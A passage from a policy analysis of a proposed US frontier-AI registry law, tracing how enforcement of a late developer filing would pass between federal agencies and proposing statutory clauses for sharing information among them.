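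If the government used BIS instead, the Defense Production Act would restrict disclosure of what the developer told BIS. The developer could also object that the government had used a national defence survey to collect evidence about a late form.

#### Who tests the model?

The Attorney General wouldn't need a model test to prove that the developer filed late. But officials would reasonably want to know what the model can do, because the developer has been running a frontier model for four months without the government knowing who owns the company or whom to call in an emergency.

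Under the FRONTIER Act, CAISI or the Energy Department could ask the developer to submit to government tests but could not require it. If the developer agreed and the Energy Department's weapons scientists found that the model gives real help with a nuclear device, they could not order the developer to stop using it. The bill makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that power.

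That rule prevents several agencies from giving a developer conflicting orders, but it makes the handover to the Commerce Secretary critical. The bill's 72-hour deadline for referring imminent dangers applies to licensed verification organisations but not to the Energy Department.

Secrecy could cause further delay, and a provisional order lasts no more than 45 days. At a hearing on the order, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind it. If the evidence is a classified weapons test, the developer may have no lawyer cleared to read it. The Secretary might then have to rely on weaker evidence or ask the Energy Department to declassify part of the test.

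#### Who sues?

The case finally goes to the Justice Department if the Under Secretary refers it, which the bill does not require for a late registration. The Attorney General may then decline to sue. By this point the developer has filed, and the undisputed penalty is only $1.2 million. A federal prosecutor with a large fraud case to finish might reasonably decide not to pursue it, but other developers would then learn that they could file late without paying a penalty.

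A recent case shows how a handover between these two departments can make it unclear who is responsible. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, for suspected smuggling of advanced chips. After lawyers for the chip maker Nvidia contacted them, the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times account relayed by Lau and colleagues.

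The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Legislators blamed the Commerce Secretary for not acting earlier, even though the Justice Department had taken over the case a year before. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and the handover may not have caused the delay.

State attorneys general who opted in could sue if federal lawyers did not, but opting in would not entitle them to registration records. They could read the public list of registered companies, but a developer that had not filed would not appear on it.

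Congress could reduce the need for lawsuits by letting the Under Secretary charge a fixed late fee, which companies could appeal. The fee would probably not damage the office's relations with developers, since officials need little judgement to apply it once they know the date the company qualified. The Attorney General could then concentrate on companies that lied or refused to file.

### Clauses that would hold the system together

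Most of these handovers could fail because an official may not share information or has no duty to do so. Congress could fix much of this in the registry statute:

| Handover | Clause |
|---|---|
| Developer to registry | The filing must state when the company first qualified and give its revenue and AI spending |
| Other agencies to registry | An agency with reason to think that an unlisted company qualifies must tell the Under Secretary within 10 days |
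| CAISI to registry | CAISI may confirm that a company has trained a frontier model, even if it learned this in voluntary tests |
| FTC to registry and Justice Department | The FTC may give both offices the records it obtains, and both must keep them confidential |
| Testers to Commerce Secretary | Government testers must report an imminent danger within 24 hours, with a version that the developer's lawyers may read |
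| Registry to Justice Department | The Under Secretary must refer an unresolved violation within 30 days, and the Attorney General must explain in writing to Congress any decision not to sue |
| Registry to state attorneys general | States that have opted in receive a copy of each referral |

The clause about CAISI needs the most care because it could discourage voluntary testing. It should cover only the existence of a model above the threshold, which the company must disclose anyway, and not any weakness the tests reveal.

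The Under Secretary should also remain responsible for a case after another agency takes over part of it. Otherwise, the FTC could think its work was finished while the Justice Department was still waiting for the records. A monthly list of open cases, showing which agency has each one and since when, would make such delays easy to spot.

Sharing also weakens security, because each agency that receives a filing is another place a spy could steal it from. The Under Secretary could limit the risk by letting other agencies read sensitive records inside the registry's own computer system and logging everyone who opens them. The Justice Department would still need copies for court, but the Energy Department's scientists could usually work without them.
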